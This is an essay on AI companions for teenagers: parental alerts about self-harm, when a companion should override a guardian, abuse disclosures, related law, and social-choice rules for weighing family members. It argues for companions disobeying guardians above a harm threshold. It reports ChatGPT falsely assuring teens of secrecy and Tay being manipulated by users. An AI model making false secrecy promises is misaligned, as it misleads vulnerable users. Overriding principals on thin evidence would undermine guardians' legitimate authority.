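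But false alarms also do harm. A mother who is told that her daughter may be harming herself, when the girl may have been writing a short story, will be frightened, and may search the girl's room, take her phone or refuse to believe that the alert was a mistake. A father who receives two false alarms may ignore a third alert. OpenAI could reduce some of this harm by telling parents in the message that alerts are sometimes wrong, and roughly how often.

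Alerts also affect teens who never trigger one, because some will stop confiding in the companion when they learn a parent might hear. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 teens in danger say nothing to it for this reason. With the same error rates, correct alerts would fall from 1,710 to 1,539, which is too small a drop to justify abolishing alerts. However, the 200 who stayed silent would lose any help the companion might have given them, and they may include those with the most reason to fear their parents' reaction. In Ford's trial with doctors, a promise of confidentiality with exceptions still did better than no promise, which suggests that a narrow and clearly explained exception won't silence most teenagers.

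### How serious the danger must be

If OpenAI alerted a parent at any mention of self-harm, it would miss fewer teens in danger but cause many more false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lower threshold raised detection from 90% to 95% and wrong flags from 1% to 3%. After the same review, alerts would reach 95 more teens in danger and cause 1,996 more false alarms, or 21 for each additional teen. Teenagers would also soon learn which words to avoid. The girl in Case 3 was talking about a friend, and a rule this sensitive might have alerted her mother before she said anything about herself.

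Requiring imminent danger, as HIPAA does, would produce far fewer false alarms. But it is hard to tell from text whether someone is in danger tonight or next month, and by the time the danger is clearly imminent, there may be little time left to act. According to Mathias Habib's parents, there were 23 days in which an adult could have helped him, and an alert sent only on the last day would have left most of that time unused.

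OpenAI's threshold for telling a parent about self-harm, a serious concern, is the best of these, though it leaves reviewers with hard judgements. They should give most weight to a wish to die, a plan, an injury that may need treatment, or self-harm that is recent and repeated. The girl in Case 3 says that she *has been* harming herself and that her mother doesn't know. That is serious enough for an alert unless she adds that another adult is already helping her, though a single episode two years ago would not be.

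The companion still has to respond well to cases below that threshold. Common Sense Media wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. According to Engadget, ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before teen mode launched and in 23% afterwards. It recommended a specific medical or mental health professional in 68% of cases before and 58% after. Some replies were good. When a tester described a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging, ChatGPT identified the physical danger and advised the tester to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. But a developer that rarely alerts parents needs its companion to give this kind of advice reliably.

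### Whom to alert

A guardian is usually the right person to tell. She is legally responsible for the child, often lives in the same house, and can take the child to a doctor. ChatGPT also already has her contact details from the linked account.

Some teenagers would accept help sooner from an aunt, a grandfather or a school counsellor than from a parent. OpenAI already lets adults choose a Trusted Contact, someone it may notify about a serious concern involving suicide, but the feature isn't available to anyone under 18. A teen version would help a girl who has no linked parent, or whose linked parent might hurt her because of an alert. She should choose the contact when she is calm, and OpenAI should confirm that the person is an adult and agrees to the role, since a 15-year-old might otherwise name her best friend. Most teens should have this contact in addition to a parent, because a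 parent will have to arrange any treatment.

A companion should alert emergency services when a child's life is in immediate danger. They can reach a child whose parents are asleep or abroad, provided that they know where she is. But officers at the door can terrify a teenager who was only describing how she felt last week, so the threshold should be higher than for alerting a parent. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. In an emergency, a companion shouldn't wait to see whether a parent replies before contacting them. It would also need to know whom to contact in each country where it is used.

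How the alert arrives may matter as much as who receives it. Push notifications and emails are unlikely to wake a parent at two in the morning. In the few cases where reviewers see an immediate threat to life, OpenAI should phone the parent and keep calling.

### Whether to tell the teen first

The companion should explain alerts to a teenager when she links her account, and remind her of them if she starts to talk about self-harm. *ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk In New AI Safety Audit* (Leong, 2026) reports that testers found ChatGPT sometimes explicitly reassured a teen that it would keep secrets. On a linked account that promise may be false, and a teenager who believes it has not had a fair chance to decide what to disclose.

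She should normally also get a warning before an alert goes out. Clinicians generally tell a young patient what they are about to share and try to get her agreement, unless this would put her at greater risk. OpenAI's description of its process includes no such step. In Case 3, a warning would let the girl tell her mother in her own words, correct a misunderstanding or explain why her mother is the wrong person to alert. Because a reviewer decides whether to send an alert, the companion can only tell her that one is possible. It can then help her write a message to her mother while the reviewer reads the flag.

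The main risk of warning a teen before sending an alert is that she will unlink her account to stop it. OpenAI could still finish any review that began before she unlinked and send the alert if the concern proves serious. It would need an exception for a teen who says she is afraid of the linked adult. If a teen seems to be in immediate danger, OpenAI should send the alert at once, and the companion should tell her at the same time and keep talking to her.

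No published study shows whether these alerts prevent self-harm or lead more teens into treatment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls but gave no number of alerts and no results. OpenAI could ask parents a week after each alert whether the concern was real, whether their child saw a professional and whether they were still talking about it. Withholding alerts about teens in danger to create a comparison group would be unethical, but the company could randomly vary how it explains alerts to newly linked teens, then compare how many unlink and how many still mention self-harm when they need help.

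## When a guardian's wishes threaten the child

OpenAI alerts the linked parent because that parent can usually help. In Case 4, the girl says this parent hits her, so an alert could lead to another beating. A guardian's instructions can also endanger a child. A father might tell the companion never to mention child abuse helplines, or never to discuss the insulin he has stopped buying for his diabetic daughter.

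The argument for disobeying a guardian who endangers a child starts from the idea that guardians hold their authority in trust for the child. An instruction that exposes the child to serious harm therefore falls outside that authority. The companion should refuse such instructions if it can recognise them well enough and if refusing does less damage than obeying.

Hardly anyone denies that a guardian's authority has some limit of this kind. People disagree about how bad a parent's decision must be before somebody else may override it, and about whether a companion is fit to judge. The companion hears only one side of the story, from a person who may be lying, joking or mistaken, and it can't investigate.

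### Three standards for overruling a parent

Medical ethicists have studied the first of these disputes for decades, because parents sometimes refuse treatment that doctors think a child needs. English courts review a parent's decision under the best-interests standard, which means they consider what would be best for the child, all things considered. The parents of Charlie Gard, a gravely ill baby, had found a doctor willing to try another treatment and had raised the money for it. Their lawyers argued that a court should step in only to prevent significant harm. The Court of Appeal disagreed, as *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them* explains. Once such a dispute reaches a court, the judge decides it on the child's best interests, and the parents' views are relevant but not decisive.

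The standard is too demanding if taken literally. A mother of three can't do what is best for each child every evening and still look after herself. Critics cited in *Harm is all you need?* have raised this problem. Diekema (2004), in *Parental refusals of medical treatment*, proposed a harm threshold instead. As Saunders (2020) summarises it, others may intervene when a parent's decision exposes the child to a significant risk of serious, preventable harm, but not merely because a better decision was available.

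Diekema attached eight conditions. Physicians Insurance's *Ethical Conflict*, a summary for doctors, lists the risk of serious harm first, followed by whether the harm is imminent and whether the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it. Diekema also asks whether the treatment works and whether a less intrusive option would be enough.

Lynn Gillam, an Australian clinical ethicist, uses the term "zone of parental discretion" for the decisions that parents should be free to make. *Hearing Parents' Voices* describes it as a protected space for decisions that are "good enough" for the child but not the best. Gillam finds the zone's limit by weighing the harm of the parents' decision against the harm of overriding them. This limit is usually close to Diekema's, but her method draws more attention to what happens to the family afterwards.

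*The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* examined 14 court cases in which parents refused treatment that was not meant to save the child's life. Courts authorised the treatment in 12, and both exceptions came from courts using a harm threshold. In one, deaf parents in Germany refused a cochlear implant for their youngest child. The court weighed the harm of not hearing against the many hours the child would spend away from home learning to speak, and sided with the parents. A Dutch court might well have authorised the implant, because the Dutch threshold counts only harm to health. Fourteen cases can't show that the choice of standard caused the difference in outcomes, but the German case shows that a decision can also depend on what the court counts as harm.

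Applied to a companion, the standards give these answers:

| The parent's instruction | Best interests | Harm threshold | Zone of parental discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at ten, even before an exam | Override, if half an hour of chemistry would do more good than the sleep | Obey | Obey |
| Don't explain contraception | Override | Override if she is likely to have sex and has nowhere else to ask | Depends also on what her parents would do to her if the companion explained it |
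| Never name a child abuse helpline | Override | Override | Override |

Saunders suggests an alternative to Diekema's harm threshold, a sufficiency threshold based on whether the child still has enough. The two could lead to different decisions when a father blocks his lonely daughter's companion. A harm test might allow it because she is no worse off than before she had the companion, but a sufficiency test might not, because what she has left may not be enough for her.

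*How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023) defends the best interests test over a threshold of significant harm. It concerns High Court disputes, where a judge can hear from parents and doctors. A companion can't do that, and if it overrode every decision it thought second-best, it would often overrule parents on very little evidence. The harm threshold is therefore the better test for when a companion should disobey a guardian. The child's best interests can still guide its advice within the limits the guardian has set.

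### What one side of the story can establish

The US Children's Bureau, which compiles the states' child protection records, finds each year that roughly three-quarters of the people responsible for confirmed maltreatment are the victim's parents. It is therefore reckless to design a companion as though the linked parent could never be the danger. But the figure doesn't show how many parents are dangerous. Child protection agencies mostly investigate parents and other caregivers and leave strangers to the police, which raises the parents' share. Most confirmed cases are neglect, and in any one year agencies confirm maltreatment of fewer than one child in a hundred. Many cases never come to light, but the figures still support trusting a parent about whom the companion has heard nothing bad.

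Once a girl writes that her father hits her, the companion can no longer rely on its general trust in parents to judge him. But her words could mean several things. She may be drafting a story, describing a slap that American law would treat as lawful discipline, or describing something far worse in mild words because she is used to it. Other alarming messages, such as "My dad is going to kill me" after a failed test, are usually figures of speech. The companion can clear up some of this by asking, though a clear answer may still be false.

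A teenager could also accuse a parent falsely to escape supervision, and some would learn to do so if an accusation switched off quiet hours. The companion's response should therefore protect a teenager who is telling the truth while giving one who is lying as little as possible. Offering a helpline number easily meets this test. Withholding alerts from the accused parent is harder, since a girl who is harming herself might accuse her mother to stop an alert about it.

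A father who suspects his daughter has talked could pick up her phone and ask the companion what she has said about him. So the companion shouldn't repeat an earlier disclosure just because somebody on her account asks, or open the next conversation by mentioning it.

How sure the companion needs to be that the child's account is true depends on the step it is considering. Let *p* be the probability that the account is true, *B* the harm the step prevents if it is true, and *C* the harm the step does if it is false. The step is worth taking when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

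Suppose, for illustration, that alerting a violent father does nine times as much harm (*B*) as leaving a gentle one uninformed (*C*). The companion should then withhold the alert whenever the chance that he is violent is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the girl is suicidal, *C* is much larger, because a gentle father might have saved her life. If *C* rose to equal *B*, the companion would need to be more than 50% sure that he is violent before withholding the alert. Telling another adult who can reach her lowers *C* again, so finding that adult matters as much as judging the father.

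A companion can therefore recognise dangerous guardians well enough to justify some responses but not others. A few lines of text can justify withholding a message from a guardian, but not treating him as guilty.

### Graded responses in Case 4

When a girl says something that suggests her father is abusing her, the companion should listen first. It can ask whether she is hurt and whether she is safe tonight, then let her tell the rest in her own words. A leading question such as "Did he punch you?" could plant a detail that an investigator would later struggle to separate from her memory. The companion shouldn't call her father an abuser or suggest that he must have had a reason.

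The companion should then help her think of someone to tell, perhaps her other parent, an aunt or the school nurse, and name a helpline such as Childhelp in the United States or Childline in Britain. Before suggesting that she call, it should ask whether anyone checks her phone. If she is in immediate danger, it should tell her to contact the emergency services and help her work out how to do so safely. The companion doesn't need to be sure her account is true to do any of this, because these steps do no harm if the account is wrong.

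If a girl tells ChatGPT that her father hits her, that alone would not set off an alert. The danger comes if she adds that she wants to die, because a reviewer could reasonably find that serious and the alert would go to her father. OpenAI states no exception for a parent whom the teen has accused. Its reviewers may withhold such alerts anyway, but she could not know that from reading the rules.

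One plain statement from a teen that her father is a danger to her should be enough to stop alerts to him while a person looks into it. His settings page should look the same as before, because he would infer from an "alerts paused" label that she had talked. To be honest with parents, OpenAI could tell all of them, when they link accounts, that it may withhold an alert if sending it could endanger the teen.

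A trained reviewer should then read the conversation and decide whether to contact another adult or a child protection agency. If the girl takes back what she said, the reviewer shouldn't treat that as proof that nothing happened, because children sometimes withdraw true accounts out of fear. The agency can visit the home and interview the family, which no reviewer can do. But a false report puts an innocent family through an investigation, so before reporting, the reviewer should have a reasonable belief that abuse is likely or a strong reason to think she is in danger tonight. The company may also have to ask her where she is.

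Quiet hours should stay in force throughout, since ending them wouldn't stop anyone from hitting her, but the lock screen should still show her how to reach help. Her father should not permanently lose control of the account until a court or an agency acts, or a guardian with better standing comes forward.

| Step | Cost if her account is wrong | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listen, and ask whether she is safe | None | None |
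| Name other adults and helplines | Almost none | None |
| Hold back alerts from the accused parent | A good parent learns of a danger late | One plain statement; more if she is suicidal and no other adult is available |
| Refer to a human reviewer | An employee reads a private conversation | One plain statement, or several hints |
| Report to an agency or the police | Officials investigate an innocent family | A reviewer's reasonable belief, or signs of immediate danger |
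| End the parent's control of the account | A good parent loses both limits and alerts | An official decision |

### The health-privacy exception

Doctors in the United States already have a rule for parents like this one. Under HIPAA, a parent is normally a child's "personal representative", who can see her medical information and exercise her rights over it. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Personal Representatives* describes when a doctor may refuse to treat a parent as the child's representative. The doctor must reasonably believe that the parent has abused or neglected her, or may do so, or that recognising the parent could endanger her. The doctor must also conclude, using professional judgement, that recognising the parent would not be in her best interests.

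HIPAA's exception requires neither proof nor a court order, and it covers abuse that hasn't happened yet. It also lets the doctor keep dealing with the parent. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, and a chatbot has no professional judgement to exercise. But a developer could voluntarily adopt the same rule, with a trained reviewer in the doctor's place.

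Another part of the HIPAA rule would help in less serious cases. If a parent agrees that a doctor may talk confidentially with a 16-year-old, the parent doesn't act as the child's representative for what the doctor and child discuss. A developer could ask parents for a similar agreement when they link accounts, before any dispute arises.

The CHATBOT Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, has no exception for suspected abuse. A father with a family account could find his daughter's accusation against him in the full record. He could also withdraw consent, and the company would then have to suspend, delete or disable her account, perhaps while she was using it to get help. The bill lets states adopt stronger protections for children, so a state might add an exception, but companies would have to work out whether it conflicted with the father's federal right to the record. It would be simpler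 for Congress to let a company withhold the record when a trained reviewer reasonably believes that opening it would endanger the child.

### Whether AI companies must report abuse

In the United States, duties to report suspected abuse come mainly from state law. States require certain professionals, such as teachers, doctors and social workers, to report it, and some, including Texas and New Jersey, require everyone to do so. These laws were written for human reporters, so a chatbot that receives the girl's message does not clearly have a duty under them. An employee who reads the message might have one, at least in a state that requires everyone to report. The duty is less clear when the girl and the employee live in different states, or when only software has processed her message.

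A separate federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and some other sexual exploitation of children, when they learn of it. Providers don't have to search for it, and the law doesn't cover a father who hits his daughter.

Legislators could make developers mandatory reporters, but if developers had to report every suspicious message, agencies would receive many jokes and stories, and girls who feared a visit from officials might say nothing. A narrower duty would apply only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and reasonably believed the child was at risk. That would protect the girl in Case 4 better than leaving the decision to each company, which may prefer not to get involved.

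### New York's limits on memory and questions

New York's Article 48 bars a companion from asking a minor unprompted questions about her emotions that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote, as The Indian Express explains. This should cause little trouble in Case 4, because "Are you safe tonight?" responds directly to a girl who has just said that her father hits her. The rule could matter before she says this, for example if she asks for help with an essay and mentions that she is writing it in the bathroom with the door locked. "Are you frightened of someone?" might then be the right question, but a cautious developer might train its companion never to ask it.

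The limit on memory hinders disclosure more. Children often reveal abuse in pieces. A girl might mention a bruise on Monday and say on Thursday that she doesn't want to go home. If the companion can't use Monday's remark, it may assume Thursday's is about an ordinary quarrel. But the same limit protects her if her father picks up the phone on Friday and questions the companion.

Article 48's ban on encouraging secrecy suits most children, but a girl whose father hits her may need advice on how to keep him from finding the conversation. The law, as described in published accounts, doesn't clearly allow that advice. New York could fix both problems by permitting questions and advice about a minor's immediate safety, and by letting her choose whether the companion remembers that she said she was in danger.

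### Gender identity and sexual orientation

A parent can disapprove of a child without being a danger to her. A companion that treated a father's religion or politics as evidence of violence would insult many decent parents and give them good reason to keep their children away from it.

Parents who want to know about a child's sexual orientation or gender identity have a serious case. They will be responsible for the child long after a teacher or a chatbot is gone from her life. They arrange her medical care, and they can't help with something other people hide from them. Many also believe they have a religious duty to guide her on these questions. They ask why an outsider who has never met them should assume they would harm her.

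The U.S. Supreme Court relied on much of this in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, its preliminary ruling against California's policies. One couple learned that their child had been living as a boy at school only when a doctor told them after the child had attempted suicide. Teachers at the child's next school kept using a male name and pronouns against the parents' instructions. The majority called parents the "primary protectors" of children's best interests. It also thought California had gone further than safety required, since the state could exempt religious objectors and still bar disclosure to parents who would abuse a child.

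Other courts have followed. In June the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept a block on a California law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a student's gender identity. It found that parents have an affirmative right to that information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California law that forbids ‘forced outing’ of trans students blocked* (2026), the judges noted that nobody had argued these parents were unfit.

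On December 3, the Tenth Circuit revived a suit by a Wyoming mother, Ashley Willey, whose daughter's school district told staff to use pupils' chosen names. Cowboy State Daily's *Appeals Court Revives Mom’s Lawsuit Over Sweetwater Schools’ Trans Policy* (2026) reports that a teacher had praised the girl's new name by email and shown her a support website with a button for closing it quickly. The judges said they would "tread carefully" and sent Willey's parental-rights claim back to the trial court.

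California argued in *Mirabelli* that its schools could weigh parents' interests against a pupil's circumstances, including the risk of harm from disclosure (Fox News, *'Huge win': Parents score Supreme Court victory in California gender policy fight*). In January the Ninth Circuit was sceptical of the parents' claim and agreed with the state that it did not forbid disclosure in every case (Walsh, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks Ruling Bolstering Parental Rights Over Gender Identity*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, however, concluded from the record that schools withheld the information even from parents who asked for it.

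Whether a parent has asked also mattered in a later California dispute. LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student’s gender identity* (2026) reports that in September a judge let the school district disclose a child's gender identity to parents who ask, but refused to lift a block on its policy of notifying parents automatically.

*Mirabelli* leaves open who decides which parents are abusive, and by what standard. Keaveney observes that a state might accept a pupil's own fear, or might demand evidence that would persuade a reasonable outsider. One state could call it abuse to refuse a child's chosen pronouns, and another could call it abuse to use them. A developer that serves families in both states needs a definition of abuse that doesn't depend on either state's position. A definition limited to violence, confinement, throwing a child out of the house, and credible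 threats of these would work, and it would exclude a refusal to use a new name.

Washington State puts an agency between some runaways and their parents. A licensed shelter must normally contact a runaway's parents within 72 hours unless it has a compelling reason not to, such as a risk of abuse. Since 2023, if the young person is seeking gender-affirming or reproductive care, the shelter notifies the state's child welfare department instead. The department must try in good faith to reach the parents, but it has no deadline and doesn't have to say where the child is. Gaffney and Lewis support the change in *LGBTIQ Rights Cases Before the Supreme Court (Part 2)*, saying that some young people had been leaving or avoiding shelters because staff would tell their parents where they were. LGB Courage Coalition's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear Important Parents’ Rights Case on Monday* objects that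 the change treats an ordinary parent like an abusive one.

Five sets of parents are challenging the law, and the Supreme Court scheduled argument for December 7, 2026, on whether they may sue. Townhall's *Parents Can't Sue Until It's Too Late* (2026), an opinion piece on the parents' side, reports a claim that parents have hesitated to discipline a daughter for fear she would run away. It also cites state figures showing that, in more than three years, licensed shelters called the department more than 185 times on other matters but never about a runaway seeking either kind of care. So the change may have affected few families directly, although some parents say it has altered how they behave at home.

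For the girl in Case 2, the parents' arguments have some force, but they don't justify alerting her parents to her orientation. The most troubling fact in *Mirabelli* was a suicide attempt, and a companion could alert parents to suicidal danger without revealing her orientation. Parents may answer that such an alert would come late, and that they might have prevented the crisis if they had known what was troubling their child. That is surely true in some families, but in others the disclosure would itself start the crisis, and the girl can judge better than the companion which kind of family she has.

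The companion should still not do what the Wyoming teacher did. It can tell the girl where to find support without steering her away from her parents or coaching her to hide it from them. If she says her father has threatened to throw her out, the question is no longer about his beliefs, and the steps for Case 4 apply.

### Religious instruction and refusals of medical care

Most religious instruction falls well within the zone of parental discretion, even when the companion's developer thinks the beliefs are false. Parents may raise a child in a strict faith, and the companion should not argue her out of it. A parent's instruction to the companion crosses the harm threshold when it cuts the child off from help, as when a father tells the companion to say that God will punish her for talking to a school counsellor.

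Medical refusals vary much more in what they put at risk. If the diabetic girl's father has stopped buying insulin because he trusts in prayer, she could die within days, and insulin would reliably prevent that. The companion should tell her to get emergency care at once, even if her account settings forbid it. Her father may believe that he is protecting her soul, and medicine can't disprove that. But a companion that serves families of every faith has to use a definition of harm that they mostly share, and nearly all of them count a child's death from untreated diabetes as harm.

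Refusing a routine vaccine usually carries a much smaller and more distant risk for the individual child. American law is also unsettled on how far it must accommodate parents' religious objections. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Supreme Court told an appeals court to reconsider Amish parents' objection to New York's school vaccine rules, which allow no religious exemption. A companion should answer a girl's questions about a vaccine accurately, but it needn't campaign against her parents' decision.

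Depression falls between these cases. Suppose a 15-year-old has felt hopeless for months, has no thoughts of suicide, and has parents who won't let her see a therapist. Under a best-interests standard, she should probably see one. Her situation might not yet meet a harm threshold, though, and a companion that pushed her to defy her parents could make home life worse. The companion can encourage her to ask them again, help her explain how she has felt, and tell her what the law allows where she lives. In Washington, anyone aged 13 or over can get outpatient mental health treatment without a parent's consent, and Gaffney and Lewis count similar laws in 30 other states. The parents in the shelter case are also challenging the Washington law.

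## Rules for weighing the three parties against one another

A developer needs a rule, written in advance, that determines whom its companion should obey when a father forbids therapy, sets a bedtime or hits his daughter. The rule could rank the parties, add up their ratings, give each party its own subjects to decide, or set a minimum standard for the minor's welfare and let the guardian decide everything above it.

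The arguments so far support an answer in each of the four cases. In Case 1 the companion should enforce the quiet hours. In Case 2 it should explain contraception and pass nothing on. In Case 3 the developer should alert the parent, normally after warning the girl. In Case 4 the companion should help her without telling the parent she has accused. A good rule should produce these answers even when somebody has a reason to mislead the companion.

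### A fixed ranking

Under a fixed ranking, the companion follows the highest-ranked party that has given an instruction. OpenAI's chain of command works this way but has no rank for guardians. Suppose a developer added one, ranking itself first, the guardian second and the minor last. The father's limit in Case 1 would then override his daughter's request, and both could have predicted that outcome.

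Rankings are also easy to test. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) checks whether a model follows the right instructions when users with different authority disagree. It compares the instructions the model accepts with a list of those it should have accepted, given each user's rank and the overall objective. Such a list is easy to write for an office where everyone knows who the manager is, but people disagree about which instructions a model should accept from members of a family.

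OpenAI gives another reason to prefer a ranking. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". With a ranking, the company doesn't have to judge each dispute, although it still decides whose instructions come first.

A ranking's main weakness is that it ignores how much is at stake. If the father ranks above his daughter, even his mildest preference overrides her most serious need. If he had barred talk of family matters in Case 4, the companion would refuse to discuss the violence and tell her to ask him. Ranking her above him would solve Case 4, but she could then lift the quiet hours in Case 1 and forbid the alert in Case 3. The developer could add an exception for abuse at the top of the ranking, but the right answer would then come from the exception rather than the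 ranking.

A ranking also can't settle a dispute between equals, such as two parents who both have custody. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies what language models do when one prompt contains two conflicting instructions of equal authority and neither is the correct one to follow. A developer that doesn't want the model to choose between a mother and a father needs another rule for these disputes.

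### A weighted sum of ratings

Another approach is to ask how much each party cares. Each party rates every possible action from 0 to 10, and the companion picks the action with the highest weighted total:

*S*(*a*) = *w* × *c*(*a*) + (0.8 − *w*) × *g*(*a*) + 0.2 × *d*(*a*)

Here *c*(*a*), *g*(*a*) and *d*(*a*) are the ratings that the child, the guardian and the developer give to action *a*. The developer has a fixed weight of 0.2, and *w* determines how the other 0.8 is split between the child and the guardian. They count equally when *w* is 0.4.

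The formula comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses between risky options in the way standard decision theory requires, and that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that a rule which breaks conditions of this kind only slightly stays close to a weighted sum, so a developer can't get far from the formula by relaxing them a little.

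Economists and philosophers disagree about what Harsanyi's theorem shows. Amartya Sen objected that it only provides a way to represent a group's preferences and has little ethical importance. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, added the assumption of a separate utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk, and showed that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions then judges outcomes by a weighted version of that utilitarian sum. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes what the philosopher John Broome calls the "standard objection", that the theorem may not support utilitarianism unless the utility numbers are connected to well-being.

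The objection applies to the companion in Case 3, where the girl might rate secrecy 9 because she badly wants it, though it may be very bad for her. It is also unclear whether her 9 means as much as her father's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". That seems too strong when one person fears a beating and the other dislikes gossip, but a ten-point scale doesn't give a developer a way to make the comparison.

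Suppose it goes ahead anyway. The ratings below are invented, and Case 4 again includes the parent's bar on family matters.

| Case | Action | Child | Guardian | Developer | Total | Total if *w* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refuse, and refer her to the parent | 1 | 10 | 6 | 9.2 − 9*w* | 5.15 |
| 4 | Help her privately | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 + 8*w* | 5.40 |
| 4 | Help her and notify the parent | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 − 4*w* | 4.60 |
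| 1 | Enforce quiet hours | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 − 6*w* | 5.70 |
| 1 | Lift quiet hours | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 + 8*w* | 5.00 |

In Case 4, private help scores higher than refusal when 1.8 + 8*w* is more than 9.2 − 9*w*, so *w* must exceed 7.4 ÷ 17, or about 0.435. Notifying the parent doesn't score highest at any weight. In Case 1, enforcement scores highest when 8.4 − 6*w* is more than 1.4 + 8*w*, so *w* must be below 0.5. A weight between 0.435 and 0.5 therefore gives the intended answer in both cases.

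The margin is alarmingly small, though. At a weight of 0.45, a girl who says her father hits her gets private help by only a quarter of a point. If the developer became more worried about lawsuits and lowered its rating of private help from 5 to 3, the companion would send her back to him. The formula also counts the father's rating of 10 in full, even though he may be the danger.

Fixed weights can also rule out a policy that everyone prefers when people expect different things to happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.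 No fixed weights produce that policy. To serve both of them well by their own expectations, the robot must give more weight over time to whoever predicts better.

Some parents already give a child's word about bedtime more weight as it proves reliable. A father who expects half an hour of chemistry to turn into two hours may relax after his daughter has stopped on time for a month. The same method would be terrible in Case 4, where the girl predicts that an alert will get her beaten, because her prediction would gain weight only after the beating.

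A developer may also combine people's preferences without having chosen a formula for doing so. Companies commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard method ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule, under idealised conditions. A reply scores well if people tend to prefer it to a random alternative, so the method favours replies that few people strongly oppose.

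This gives a worrying result in Case 4. Suppose a third of the people comparing replies share the girl's order of preference, a third share her father's and a third share the developer's. If each group gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, helping her and notifying her father gets 4 points, refusing gets 3 and helping her privately gets 2. The winning option is nobody's last choice, but under it a violent father would learn that his daughter has talked.

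### Misreporting

The ratings in the table are honest. In Case 1 the girl gives enforcement a 3 because she knows sleep is worth something. If she gives it a 0 instead, enforcement's total becomes 8.4 − 9*w*, and it wins only when *w* is below about 0.412. Case 4 still needs *w* above 0.435, so no single weight gives the intended answer in both cases.

Small changes don't help much. If she also rates refusal 0 in Case 4, the limit there drops to about 0.411, which leaves a range of workable weights less than 0.001 wide. If the developer gives up its share, leaving only the weights *w* and 1 − *w*, then *w* must be above 0.53 in Case 4 and below 0.47 in Case 1, so no single weight works for both. The developer could use a different weight in each case, but whoever chose each weight would then be deciding that case.

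Parents can exaggerate too. Suppose the companion adds a compromise to Case 1, half an hour of chemistry before the lock, and keeps *w* at 0.45. The girl rates it 8 and her father and the developer each rate it 6, so it wins with 6.9 points. Her father finds the compromise acceptable but would prefer full enforcement, so he rates it 0 instead. Its total falls to 4.8, and enforcement wins with 5.7. If the girl anticipates this and rates enforcement 0, lifting the limit altogether wins with 5.0, which is the result her father likes least.

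In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem that shows how general this problem is. If a rule picks one outcome from people's rankings, at least three outcomes can win, and people may rank them in any order, then either one person always decides or someone can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proved a broader version that also covers ratings.

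One exception is a choice between only two options. The three parties could then vote on Case 1, and nobody would gain by voting against their real preference. But votes don't show how much each party cares, and adding the half-hour compromise as a third option could again let someone gain by voting insincerely. The other exception is a dictator, someone whose choice always wins, so the girl gains nothing by exaggerating when a fixed ranking puts her father above her.

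*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to AI systems that serve several people. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person whose goals it has to learn from what she does. The paper extends this to several people with different goals. The robot watches each person act, infers what they want, and then maximises a combination of their goals, such as the sum of their scores or the score of the worst-off person. The paper shows that if people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards, any deterministic method can reward strategic behaviour unless it has only two possible outcomes or lets one person dictate the outcome.

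They also ran a simulation in which one of two people could mislead the robot by moving unnaturally around a small grid. Honest behaviour served that person best when the two people's goals overlapped, but misleading behaviour did better when they didn't. This result is discouraging because a companion needs a rule only when family members' goals conflict.

In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to discourage people from lying about what they want. Lying becomes less attractive if people have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. In one voting model with three voters and three options, the share of preferences that gave a voter a reason to lie fell from a third to a ninth once the vote itself had direct consequences for the voter. The paper also treats an AI system's creators as principals whose aims may differ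 from its users' aims. Its example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, but within a day pranksters had taught it racist remarks by sending it extreme messages.

A family could require a similar sacrifice in Case 1. A father might give his daughter three late passes a term. If she uses one on an ordinary Tuesday, she won't have it on the night before an exam, so her choice shows how much that Tuesday matters to her. Nobody should use this method in Case 4, because a frightened girl shouldn't have to give something up to be believed.

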